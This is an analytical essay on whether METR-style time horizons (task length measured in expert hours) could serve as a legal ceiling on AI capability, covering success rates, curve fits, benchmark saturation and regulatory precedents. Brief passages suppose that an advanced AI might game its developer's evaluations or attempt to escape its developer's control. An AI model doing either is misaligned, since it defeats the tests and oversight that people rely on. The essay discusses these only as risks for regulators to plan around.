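A software limit could prohibit a system that is far from superintelligent. For example, a company might train an AI only to translate old banking programs into modern languages. A large translation might take a person 300 hours, and the old program provides a perfect way to check the new one. The system could easily exceed a 167-hour limit even if it couldn't do other work, such as planning a holiday. Some legislators might accept this error because powerful coding systems can also find security holes and help build stronger AI. But if those two dangers are the reason for the limit, testing for them directly would be more accurate than counting hours on general software tasks.

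The opposite error, in which a dangerous system stays below the limit, is more worrying. A model that designs proteins may be unable to write code and so have a software horizon of zero, no matter how much it could help somebody design a toxin. An exceptionally persuasive system could also stay below a software limit, because METR's tasks don't involve persuading anyone. Kwa notes that they contain no extended interaction with a person.

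Adding more fields would help, but the law would need a rule for combining them. If exceeding the limit in any one field made a system illegal, each added field would create another chance of a false alarm. With ten fields and an independent 5% chance of error in each, a lawful system would have about a 40% chance of being wrongly found over the limit in at least one. The translation system would also still be illegal.

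If a system broke the law only when it exceeded the limit in every field, its weakest field would determine whether it was legal. Given the 2025 gap between software and visual computer use, a system could stay legal for another 19 to 24 months after its software horizon passed the limit, even at the faster growth rate. A company could extend this period by leaving its model bad at visual computer use. During that time, the system might be superhuman at mathematics, programming and science.

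Requiring a system to exceed the limit in most fields, say seven out of ten, fits the definition of superintelligence better. The company couldn't avoid the limit by leaving its system weak in one skill, and narrow systems would stay legal. Regulators would still have to choose reasonably distinct fields, since seven kinds of programming would recreate the software limit. They would also need separate rules for dangerous narrow systems such as the protein model, which a test of breadth would allow by design.

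## Which success rate should a limit use?

Even a rule that tests ten separate fields has to specify how often a system must succeed at tasks of a given length before it breaks the limit. METR's headline figures use a 50% success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays from METR's report on GPT-5 that the model's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% but 25 minutes at 80%. A one-hour limit would therefore have prohibited GPT-5 at a 50% success rate and permitted it at 80%.

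Kwa and colleagues found in the original paper that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at almost the same speed. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, cites their doubling times as 213 days at 80% and 212 days at 50%. A forecaster can therefore use either rate. But if a legislator keeps the number of hours and raises the rate from 50% to 80%, AI systems reach the limit 2 to 2.6 doublings later. That is a delay of 14 to 18 months if horizons double every seven months, and 7 to 9 months if they double every 3.6 months.

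The rate can also change which model looks stronger. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour and 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 32 minutes for o3. At 80%, o3 and Claude 4 Opus had the longest horizon, at 20 minutes.

### Converting one rate into another

METR's curve gives the success rate on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. To find the horizon at another success rate q, set the formula equal to q and solve for t. Rearranging gives (t/h)^β = (1 − q)/q, and therefore

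t = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

At a 50% success rate, the fraction (1 − q)/q is 1, so the horizon is h. The fraction is 1/4 at 80% and 4 at 20%, so the 80% horizon is shorter than h by the same factor that the 20% horizon is longer.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.8 has a 20% horizon of about 90 hours and an 80% horizon of about 2 hours and 50 minutes, since 4^1.25 is about 5.7. At 99%, the fraction is 1/99 and the horizon drops to 3 minutes.

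The figures for 20% and 99% are extrapolated from the curve. TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, so the 90-hour figure is for longer tasks than any agent attempted in that suite. TH1.1 has short tasks, but far too few to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one.

The horizons at other success rates depend heavily on the curve's steepness, β. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over an hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. At that β, the agent with the 16-hour horizon would have a 20% horizon of 161 hours, an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 35 minutes, and a 99% horizon of 27 seconds.

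### Half of the tasks, or half of the time?

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent always solves half of the tasks, or that it solves each task half of the time. METR says actual performance falls between these two cases, since GPT-5 always passed some tasks near its horizon and never passed others.

This spread between tasks does little harm to the estimate at 50%, but it matters a lot at 80%, as Jonas Moss explains in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026). Moss separates two meanings of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which its success rate is 80% averaged over all tasks of that length, easy and hard.

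Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of completing the typical two-hour task. Half of the two-hour tasks are easier than the typical one, and it passes those 97% of the time. The other half are harder by the same factor in odds, and it passes those 35% of the time. Its average success rate is then only 66%, because an easier task can raise its chance by at most 20 points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 80. If the typical task had a 50% chance, the same spread would give 88% and 12%, which still average 50%. The two definitions therefore agree at 50% but differ at higher rates.

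Moss fitted a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty, then calculated the 80% horizon in two ways. The typical horizon is for a task of average difficulty for its length, and the marginal horizon averages success over tasks of varying difficulty. The marginal horizon was about a tenth as long as the typical one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was less than one minute. METR's own estimate was about 15 minutes. Using the marginal horizon delays the predicted date of a one-month 80% horizon by 11 to 20 months, depending on the assumed growth curve.

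In the comments, METR's researchers disputed Moss's claim that METR calculates the typical horizon. Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal one, because it fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length. Moss accepted that "typical" was wrong but doubted that METR's figure was properly marginal either. Barry had built a similar model using the marginal definition. Its 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were much shorter.

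Barry argues convincingly that the results differ because Moss treated METR's estimates of human times as measurements, which makes errors in the estimates look like extra variation in difficulty. Still, for a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's marginal figure was about 5 minutes. If Barry's model gave roughly double METR's figure, the two statisticians differed by a factor of about 17 despite using the same definition and much the same data. Moss thinks that estimates at 80% currently depend mostly on assumptions. A company facing a ban based on the 80% horizon could easily find an expert to defend a lower number.

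### Why the ends of the curve are uncertain

METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results at one end affect the fit at the other. METR notes that an agent's 80% horizon can get shorter if the agent improves on the hard tasks near its 20% horizon. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the best-fitting curve, so it drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

Failures on trivial tasks also flatten the curve. When Barry edited out Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks, its 50% horizon fell but its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. Errors in the human times lengthen the strongest models' 50% horizons but shorten their 80% horizons. For example, a model may fail a task labelled as 30 minutes because it really takes 5 hours, and such failures pull the 80% horizon down. Barry's rough correction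 for these errors would lengthen the 80% horizon by about 20%, though he could not rule out anything from zero to 50%.

These data include far too few tasks to support a 99% horizon. METR says it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, and TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row, so showing that an agent fails less than 1% of the time requires a perfect score on roughly 300 tasks. Timing one person on each of 300 16-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours, nearly twice all the human time behind TH1.0.

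The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and METR would report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. METR still expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar speed, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been so similar.

### Is there a half-life?

A good theory of why agents fail could fill in the parts of the curve that nobody can measure. In 2025, Ord proposed a simple one in which an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would need. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate.

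This would explain why an AI that can do a day's work can't just do it twice to produce two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's part, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. Ord's curve has one adjustable number instead of two, and he judged that it fitted METR's data about as well. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of steps in which one failure ruins the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

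On this theory, the horizon at success rate q is h × ln q/ln 0.5, where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

People didn't fit the constant-risk pattern. METR's participants succeeded half of the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant risk predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to the AI results. Its parameter k is below 1 if the risk of failure falls as a task goes on and above 1 if the risk rises. Every AI model had a k below 1, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a k of about 0.37. Hamilton interprets this to mean that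 someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, whereas AI keeps failing at a higher rate throughout.

In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and stopped assuming a constant half-life. The table below shows what each theory implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Success rate | METR's curve, β = 0.8 | Constant risk | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
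|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 h | 37 h | 65 h |
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 2 h 50 min | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 90% | 1 h 2 min | 2 h 26 min | 42 min |
| 99% | 3 min | 14 min | 50 s |

The theories differ by a factor of about two at 20% and 80%, and by a factor of 17 at 99%. The data aren't enough to decide which to use. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and METR's curve for another seven. He estimates that telling the two apart at the easy end would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord notes that when both curves are fitted to METR's data, the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and he concludes that horizons at that level are deeply uncertain.

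### What the curve can't show

Ord's revision went too far in one respect. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve alone can't show whether the risk of failure falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

Suppose that half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and that an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on the hard ones and 16 hours on the easy ones, with constant risk within each task. Its overall success rate falls by 27%, from 100% to 73%, over the first hour of task length. Between 16 and 17 hours it falls by only about 4% of its 16-hour value, because by then the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks and its remaining successes come from the easy ones. Anyone who looked only at the combined curve would conclude that the agent becomes more dependable as it works. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote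 to his 2025 paper.

Zhao shows that, in general, if METR's curve has a steepness of β, any value of k from β upwards can produce it exactly, given the right mixture of task difficulties. So if β is 0.8, the risk within each task might be falling, constant or rising, and we could not tell which even with unlimited data on single attempts.

Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether the risk of failure changes during the task. Zhao compares the usual curve of success rate against task length with the curve for succeeding twice in two attempts. If the risk is constant, two attempts at a task carry as much total risk as one attempt at a task twice as long, so the second curve is the first shifted one doubling towards shorter tasks. If the risk rises during a task, the shift is smaller, because a task less than twice as long already carries twice the total risk. If the risk falls, the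 shift is larger.

Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no model whose shift was clearly larger than one doubling, so there is no sign that the risk falls. For the five strongest models in the TH1.0 data, the shift was clearly smaller than one doubling, even when he compared only attempts from separate batches. GPT-5's shift was about 0.3 doublings, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. These smaller shifts suggest that the risk rises, perhaps because errors build up.

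The evidence for a rising risk is weaker in TH1.1. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough attempts in separate batches, and three of those had a shift clearly below one. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten had a shift clearly below one. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. Testing this would require agents to attempt the same task cut to several lengths.

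The dispute has limited importance for a law, because a regulator who tests an agent on 40-hour tasks learns how often it succeeds at them, whatever causes its failures. The cause matters when someone extrapolates from week-long tasks to year-long ones, and it also affects how much retrying helps an agent.

### Trying again

An agent's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. Zhao reports a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four attempts out of four. It was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If every task of a given length were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that 50% chance would require an 84% success rate per attempt, and on a curve with a β of 0.8 the horizon would be about eight times shorter. Much of the unpredictability therefore comes from which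 task the agent gets, and less of it from chance variation between attempts.

*Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, a Princeton study, reports that every model tested still had a large gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding always. Agents attempted each task in two benchmarks five times, with reworded instructions, and the researchers also introduced faults into the tools. Over 18 months, the agents' accuracy improved substantially but their reliability improved only modestly. This is some evidence against METR's expectation that horizons at very high success rates will keep pace with the 50% horizon, although rewording and broken tools are a harsher test than METR's identical attempts.

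Retrying a task helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. Four independent attempts with a 20% chance each would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Under Zhao's fitted values for GPT-5 on TH1.1, four attempts at a task at the model's 20% horizon would give only about a 27% chance, because the model would fail again at most of the tasks it had failed once.

### Which rate fits which danger?

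An employer who wants to replace a worker needs a high success rate, particularly where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Epoch AI suggests that real tasks often require 95% or more, with self-driving cars as the classic example, but says the right figure is unclear. METR says that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or above. A longer horizon also doesn't reduce human work proportionally, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

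High success rates are a poor guide to superintelligence, though, because people don't meet them on these tasks. METR's participants were skilled professionals, with a 1.5-hour horizon and a β of 0.53. The formula therefore gives them an 80% horizon of about 7 minutes and a 99% horizon of about one second. METR considers its human results artificially low, but a legislator still could not treat a 99% horizon as the human expert standard.

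For some kinds of harm, a low success rate is enough. A criminal who uses AI to break into computer networks can tell at once whether an attack has worked, and a failed attempt may cost only a few dollars of computing. Retrying the same network may achieve little, but he can try others, so an AI that succeeds only 20% of the time could still break into 20 of 100 hospitals. The same reasoning applies to AI that speeds up AI research, because a laboratory can try many ideas and keep the ones that improve a test score.

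A low success rate is less dangerous when each attempt takes a lot of time or money, or when failure has consequences. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may need weeks of laboratory work to find out whether a design works, and an AI trying to escape its developer's control might get only one attempt before somebody noticed. But a ceiling applies to a system however it is used, so the law has to account for uses in which occasional success is enough, and that favours setting the limit at a low success rate.

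A limit set at a high success rate is also easier to evade. A model that fails 2% of all tasks at random has no 99% horizon, so even a very capable one would be legal under any limit at that rate, and its users could run it again when it failed. Barry's edited data suggest that a few failures on trivial tasks can roughly halve the measured 80% horizon. The same failures lengthen the 50% horizon, so a company close to a limit at that rate would have a reason to fix them.

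### The same system, legal and illegal

Zhao's fitted curves for two models in TH1.1 show how much the choice of success rate matters. The 50% horizons come directly from his fits, and the others follow from the formula.

| Success rate | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.6 | Under a 10-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 h | 109 h | both illegal |
| 50% | 5 h 36 min | 11 h 4 min | only Opus 4.6 illegal |
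| 80% | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 8 min | both legal |

Opus 4.6 would be eleven times over the limit at a 20% success rate and far below it at 80%. At 80% it would also look no more capable than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although its 50% horizon is twice as long.

Part of this difference in steepness between the two models is probably noise, because Barry's curve with a shared β predicts unseen results better than METR's curves with separate ones. When Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, the shared β was more accurate on 11 of 12 measures. If all agents had the same β, changing the success rate would multiply every agent's time horizon by the same factor. A limit of 90 hours at 20%, 16 hours at 50%, or 2 hours and 50 minutes at 80% would then prohibit the same systems. The law could use whichever rate testers can measure best, and lower the number of hours to be more cautious.

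A limit should probably use a 50% success rate. With 100 independent tasks of about the right length and a β of 0.8, sampling error alone would leave a 50% horizon uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in each direction. The factor would be about 1.8 for a 20% or 80% horizon and more than 10 for a 99% horizon. The typical and marginal definitions also agree at 50%. An 80% horizon has one advantage, which is that it falls at shorter task lengths, where more tasks have measured human times. A 20% horizon requires tasks several times longer than a 50% horizon does, and the longest tasks are the scarcest.

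A legislature worried about occasional success could therefore set its limit at a 20% success rate and convert it to the equivalent 50% limit. Suppose it wanted no AI to have more than a 20% chance of completing a task that takes an expert a month, or 167 hours. The 50% limit would be about 30 hours if β is 0.8 and about 17 hours if β is 0.6. The leading models of November 2026, with horizons of about a work week, would already exceed both.

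If the legislature instead wanted to prohibit only systems that complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, it would need to set the 50% limit between about 940 and 1,700 hours. Starting from 40 hours, AI would reach 940 hours after about four and a half doublings, or about 16 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months. A promise to ban AI that "can do a month of expert work" could therefore mean a limit that today's products have already passed, or one that AI would not reach until 2028.

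## Can the measure reach superintelligence?

The 50% limits calculated above range from 17 hours to about 1,700 hours. METR ran into trouble at the bottom of that range in 2026 because its task suite was close to saturation. A test is saturated when AI systems solve nearly all its tasks, so their scores no longer show which systems are stronger.

### How the first suites ran out

METR researcher David Rein said in a podcast interview recorded in September 2025 (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that the hardest tasks took people roughly 6 to 10 hours. The best models then had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours, so the tasks could still measure somewhat longer horizons. In February 2026, even the larger TH1.1 suite had very little capacity to measure models beyond Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

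The upper end is so far above the estimate because TH1.1, like the first suite, has few long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March that it was really hard to tell levels of capability apart in this range.

The shortage of long tasks was predictable. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors 8 hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. Sixteen hours is about half the length of the longest task in TH1.1, which METR had released barely three months earlier.

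A nearly saturated suite can still show that a model exceeds a low limit. A regulator could be confident that Opus 4.6 was over a 5-hour limit, though nobody could have shown that it was under a 50-hour one.

If an agent passes every task, the best-fitting horizon in METR's formula is infinite, even if the tasks are only 30 hours long. Raising the horizon h makes every pass more probable, and there are no failures that a higher h would make less probable, so the fit keeps improving as h increases.

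### The longer suite

METR responded with TH2, which Kinniment and colleagues introduced on 20 November. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. METR still measures difficulty by human working time, but Kinniment and colleagues describe using both timed attempts and estimates of difficulty. The top of the scale therefore probably depends heavily on estimates, as it did in TH1.1. Kinniment and colleagues also include diagnostics for the time horizon, as Fithian had recommended.

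TH2 extends the range, since Faisal reports a time horizon of one work week for GPT-6 Astra, which is longer than any task in TH1.1. How much further TH2 can measure depends on how many of its tasks are well above that length. If measurements again become unreliable at about half the length of the longest task, measuring a 40-hour horizon requires tasks of up to about 75 hours. A 167-hour limit would require tasks of about 310 hours, and a 1,700-hour limit would require tasks that take a person more than a year and a half.

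In March, Cotra doubted that her colleagues could build software tasks that would measure AI agents' true horizons through the end of the year. They did better than she feared, but they still wrote in the title of their report that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". Horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so doubling the length of the longest tasks keeps a suite useful for only another 3.6 months.

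### Why long tasks are hard to build

Kwa, writing for METR, calls both building tasks and timing people on them "super expensive", and says the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result. If a regulator wanted 100 tasks of about a work-month each, with four people timed on every one, the timed attempts would take 66,800 hours, or 33 years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, they would cost about $6.7 million, and perhaps twice that if only half the attempts succeeded.

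A government could afford this. The delay is a bigger problem, because timing a year-long task takes a year. Horizons would grow about tenfold in that year at the current rate, so the regulator would have to start long before any AI came close to the limit.

Suitable experts would also be hard to find, because most have jobs and few would leave them for several months to work on an artificial problem. Rein says METR matches people to tasks by hand and sometimes gets it wrong, for instance because someone has never used a tool the task depends on. METR can easily replace a two-hour attempt that fails for this reason, but a two-month attempt would be much harder to replace.

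The need to mark results adds a bias, because the long tasks that are easiest to mark are ones on which AI does unusually well. Cotra lists some very long jobs that AI agents had already done by March, though not perfectly: writing a web browser, writing a compiler for the programming language C, and moving a large game to a new platform. These would take a person weeks or months. She guessed that agents' horizons on such precisely specified work were already above 100 hours, when METR's suite gave 12 hours. Testers can check a compiler fairly easily by running it on existing programs and seeing whether those programs work. A suite full of easily marked tasks would make AI look more capable at long work in general than it is, while a more typical suite would need human reviewers.

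An agent's budget also matters more on long tasks. Rein recalled in 2025 that METR limited agents to about 8 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That was still at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert. Rein expects very long tasks to become expensive, and wants to measure success rate and cost together. An agent that runs out of budget halfway through a three-month task counts as failing it, so a legal limit in hours would need to state how much testers must spend.

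### When is a long project a long task?

METR doesn't count work as a single task if it can be trivially split. This excludes easy cases such as a thousand one-hour maths problems or a search for a few facts in 10 million words of text. Most long projects fall somewhere between these cases and work that can't be split at all.

Cotra suspects that long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks. If so, few tasks are intrinsically a year long. She compares large software projects to a hundred-question arithmetic test, which is really a hundred 30-second tasks.

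A 167-hour project might begin with 27 hours of design and then divide into seven independent pieces of 20 hours each. One person would need a month to finish it, while seven people would need 47 hours. No part, including the design, takes longer than 27 hours. METR would probably count this as a month-long task, because a split that takes 27 hours to design is hardly trivial. But several copies of an AI that can reliably do 27-hour tasks might be able to complete it.

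Cunningham, Cotra's colleague at METR, proposed instead measuring how long a large team would take, as a better guide to a task's intrinsic difficulty. By that measure, the project above would take 47 hours and the thousand maths problems one hour. This seems closer to what a legislature wants to know, but it would be even harder to measure. Few organisations would assign several teams to the same project just to time them, and a team's speed also depends on how well its members work together.

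Kwa points out that most work that takes people months involves collaboration, which METR's tasks leave out. A three-year horizon could mean either that an AI can take a person's place on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job with no feedback. Without collaborative tasks to go by, he sees no right answer about which is meant.

Supervision could greatly change an AI's measured time horizon. Suppose that in 5% of weeks an AI makes a mistake that would ruin its project if nobody caught it. Its chance of finishing 150 working weeks without supervision is about 1 in 2,000. If a manager catches 95% of those mistakes in time, the chance rises to 69%. The same system would be far below a three-year limit when tested alone and over it when tested with the manager. Legislators would have to say how much help the AI gets, and the people whose completion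 times are used to measure task length should get the same help.

### Tasks that no person has finished

Cotra suggests that struggling with a hard mathematical conjecture for a year before breaking through may really be a year-long task. AI has since settled a conjecture that no person had settled in any length of time. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

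It isn't clear what human time to assign to this task. METR averages the times of successful human attempts, and there were none before the AI's proof. ErnestScribbler notes that METR uses a heuristic estimate in such cases. But an expert can estimate the length of a programming job by comparing it with similar jobs that people have finished, and there is no good comparison for an unsolved problem.

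The problem stood for 80 years, but nobody worked on it full time for that long. Adding up everyone's hours would be wrong even if somebody had recorded them. If 100 mathematicians each gave up after 500 hours, we would know only that such a person needs more than 500 hours, not that one of them would have succeeded after 50,000. A regulator could instead ask how long an expert would take after hearing the main idea, perhaps a few weeks, but that leaves out finding the idea, which people couldn't do.

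An official length of either 100 or 50,000 hours would be defensible, a difference of nine doublings. At the current growth rate, the two lengths would give dates 32 months apart for when AI reached this level. One solved problem also gives no success rate. Calculating a horizon requires counting failures too, and companies have little reason to announce those.

METR designed its scale to factor out expertise, which is part of what makes such problems hard, by timing only people who have it. Rein explains that other benchmarks already test whether AI can answer questions that few people can. Models could solve Olympiad mathematics problems while failing at mundane jobs not much harder than booking a flight, and METR wanted to measure what they lacked. Rein suggests that the remaining difficulty is something like the number of actions a task requires.

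Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, raised the good objection that a scale of human time rates two tasks as equally difficult even when far fewer people know how to do one of them. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and solving a certain simple kind of differential equation takes about as long for someone who knows how. Rein agreed that this describes much of what is going on in the work.

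The objection is serious for superintelligence. Much of the difference between a good expert and a system far beyond all experts probably lies in problems that few or no people can solve. An AI could get much better at these problems while its measured horizon barely changed. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores avoid part of this difficulty because they can rank tasks by which AIs solve them, without using human completion times. The scores could in principle extend past human ability, but a limit on that part of the scale would no longer correspond to a number of hours.

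### The infinite horizon

Kwa argues that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon. That would leave another gap at the top of the scale, because METR's curve can't give a finite horizon for a system whose success rate never falls to 50%.

The time horizon of an AI that matches humans depends on which humans it matches. METR's participants had a horizon of about 1.5 hours, so an AI that copied them perfectly, including their failures, would score the same. To have an infinite horizon, it would have to match the person best suited to each task at least half of the time. That is much harder than matching an average professional, but it falls short of superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans.

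*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI's reliability crosses that of people. Under this definition, the horizon becomes infinite once the AI is at least as reliable as people at every length, which the essay forecasts for roughly 2026–2027. But comparing an AI with poorly motivated people can produce a nearly infinite horizon too early, as the figure in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows.

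Every finite limit falls below the point at which AI matches the best people at tasks of all lengths. A superintelligence would exceed any such limit, whether 100 hours or a million, so in principle any of them would prohibit it. But a legislature couldn't use hours to permit AI that equals the best experts while banning AI that far exceeds them, because both would have an infinite horizon.

If growth is faster than exponential, very high limits would also be reached closer together than their sizes suggest. If the horizon starts at 16 hours, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after 19 months and 20,000 after 24. Raising the limit from 2,000 hours to 20,000 would then postpone the ban by only five months, compared with 12 under exponential growth. The essay finds little support so far for such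 growth in METR's own horizons, but a legislature choosing between two very high limits should consider how little time might separate them.

### A limit well below superintelligence

A law could prevent superintelligence without measuring it if it set a limit that AI reliably reaches before superintelligence, low enough that testers can still measure it and regulators still have time to act. The definition of superintelligence supports this approach, because a system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work must be able to do long software tasks, and so must be over any moderate limit on them.

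Nearly every measurement problem gets easier as the limit comes down. Experts can finish the tasks, regulators can afford to time them, and fewer of the results depend on how people divide the work. The tests are also more trustworthy. Rein warns that if AI starts improving very quickly, a system may understand exactly how its developer is evaluating it and be able to game the tests. It would be safer to catch a system before it can do that.

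The definition doesn't guarantee that anyone will test the system in time, though. A company could begin a training run with a model well below the limit and finish with one far above it. The measured horizon rose by about 1.3 doublings in a single release, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and a larger training run could produce a larger jump. The limit would have to be far enough below superintelligence to allow for both the largest plausible jump and the measurement error, and the law would need to require tests during training.

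A low limit would also prohibit useful systems that are nowhere near superintelligence. Leading models have time horizons of about a work week, so a 30-hour limit would already ban products on sale. The legislature therefore needs to know at what level of capability the danger begins. One candidate is the point at which AI can do a large part of AI research. Rein says METR worries most about this, because progress might then become very fast. He adds that research also needs computing power and data, which could hold progress back however much AI labour there is.

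Cotra suggests that AI able to do 80-hour tasks reliably might manage projects of any size, which gives a rough estimate of the relevant horizon. If "reliably" means 80% of the time, the corresponding 50% horizon on METR's curve is about 450 hours for a β of 0.8 and 800 hours for a β of 0.6. Starting from 40 hours, AI would reach those horizons in 13 to 16 months at the current rate. The true level could be higher, because Cotra doubts that projects divide so cleanly into smaller tasks, or lower, because AI may greatly speed up research while people still do the planning.

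### What would show that a number of hours marks the level?

The evidence so far is mixed. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI probably drove much of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence. If METR is right, AI was already speeding up research substantially when the best published horizons were about a work week. However, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its general capability index.

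These findings are compatible, because an assistant can double a team's pace without being able to replace any of its members. But they make it hard to say at what time horizon, in hours, AI research would speed up sharply. Kwa says converting a horizon into a research speed-up requires knowing how much time people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the AI's output and writing code themselves. He suggests getting this from screen recordings or the logs of programming tools, which the companies hold.

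To justify a limit of, say, 500 hours, a regulator would want time horizons and direct measurements of research speed from several companies, over several generations of models. If research sped up sharply at about the same horizon at each company, that horizon would be a reasonable marker. If one company saw the change at 50 hours and another at 1,000, no single limit would work for both. Only one such estimate exists so far, in METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

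The regulator should also look for exceptions. If a team of agents with 100-hour horizons could run a research programme without people, a 500-hour limit would be too high, whatever the average across companies. Testers could check this by giving teams of current agents a research project and the computing power to carry it out. They would need to repeat the check whenever developers found better ways to make agents work together.

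The distance from the limit to superintelligence is the hardest thing to establish, because nobody has seen AI cover it. If computing power and data hold research back, AI might take many years to get from a 500-hour horizon to superintelligence, and a factor-of-two error in the measured horizon would matter little. If they don't, it might take less than a year, and the same error could amount to a large part of that time. Experiments that give AI researchers more labour but no more computing power could help show which is more likely. Until somebody runs them, the case for a limit is strongest close to the levels AI has already reached, where regulators can observe what the systems do, and it gets weaker with every doubling of the horizon beyond them.

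## How would a law use a time horizon, and who would measure it?

Whatever number of hours a legislature chose, it would need a rule that courts could apply and somebody able to test the systems. No known law, bill or treaty draft uses the length of human tasks as a threshold for AI, so the nearest precedents are company policies and a law that sets its threshold by a different measure.

### Precedents

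Anthropic has come closest to using the unit in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. The 2024 version reportedly had a checkpoint for models able to do software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Reaching such a checkpoint prompts a closer look but doesn't prohibit anything. Such numbers also go out of date quickly. On METR's TH1.1 suite, the longest 50% horizon rose from about two hours with o3 in April 2025 to twelve with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so models passed through the whole range in ten months.

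The version of the policy in force since July 2026 has a threshold based on speed. As Cotra describes it, a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, capabilities improving twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's work is a plausible cause of the speedup.

Most company thresholds describe an ability and contain no number. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. The developer decides in advance that this ability would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards, then tests for it.

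The European Union's AI Act sets a numerical threshold for training computation, not for time horizons. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer may still sell such a model but has extra duties, such as testing it and reporting serious incidents.

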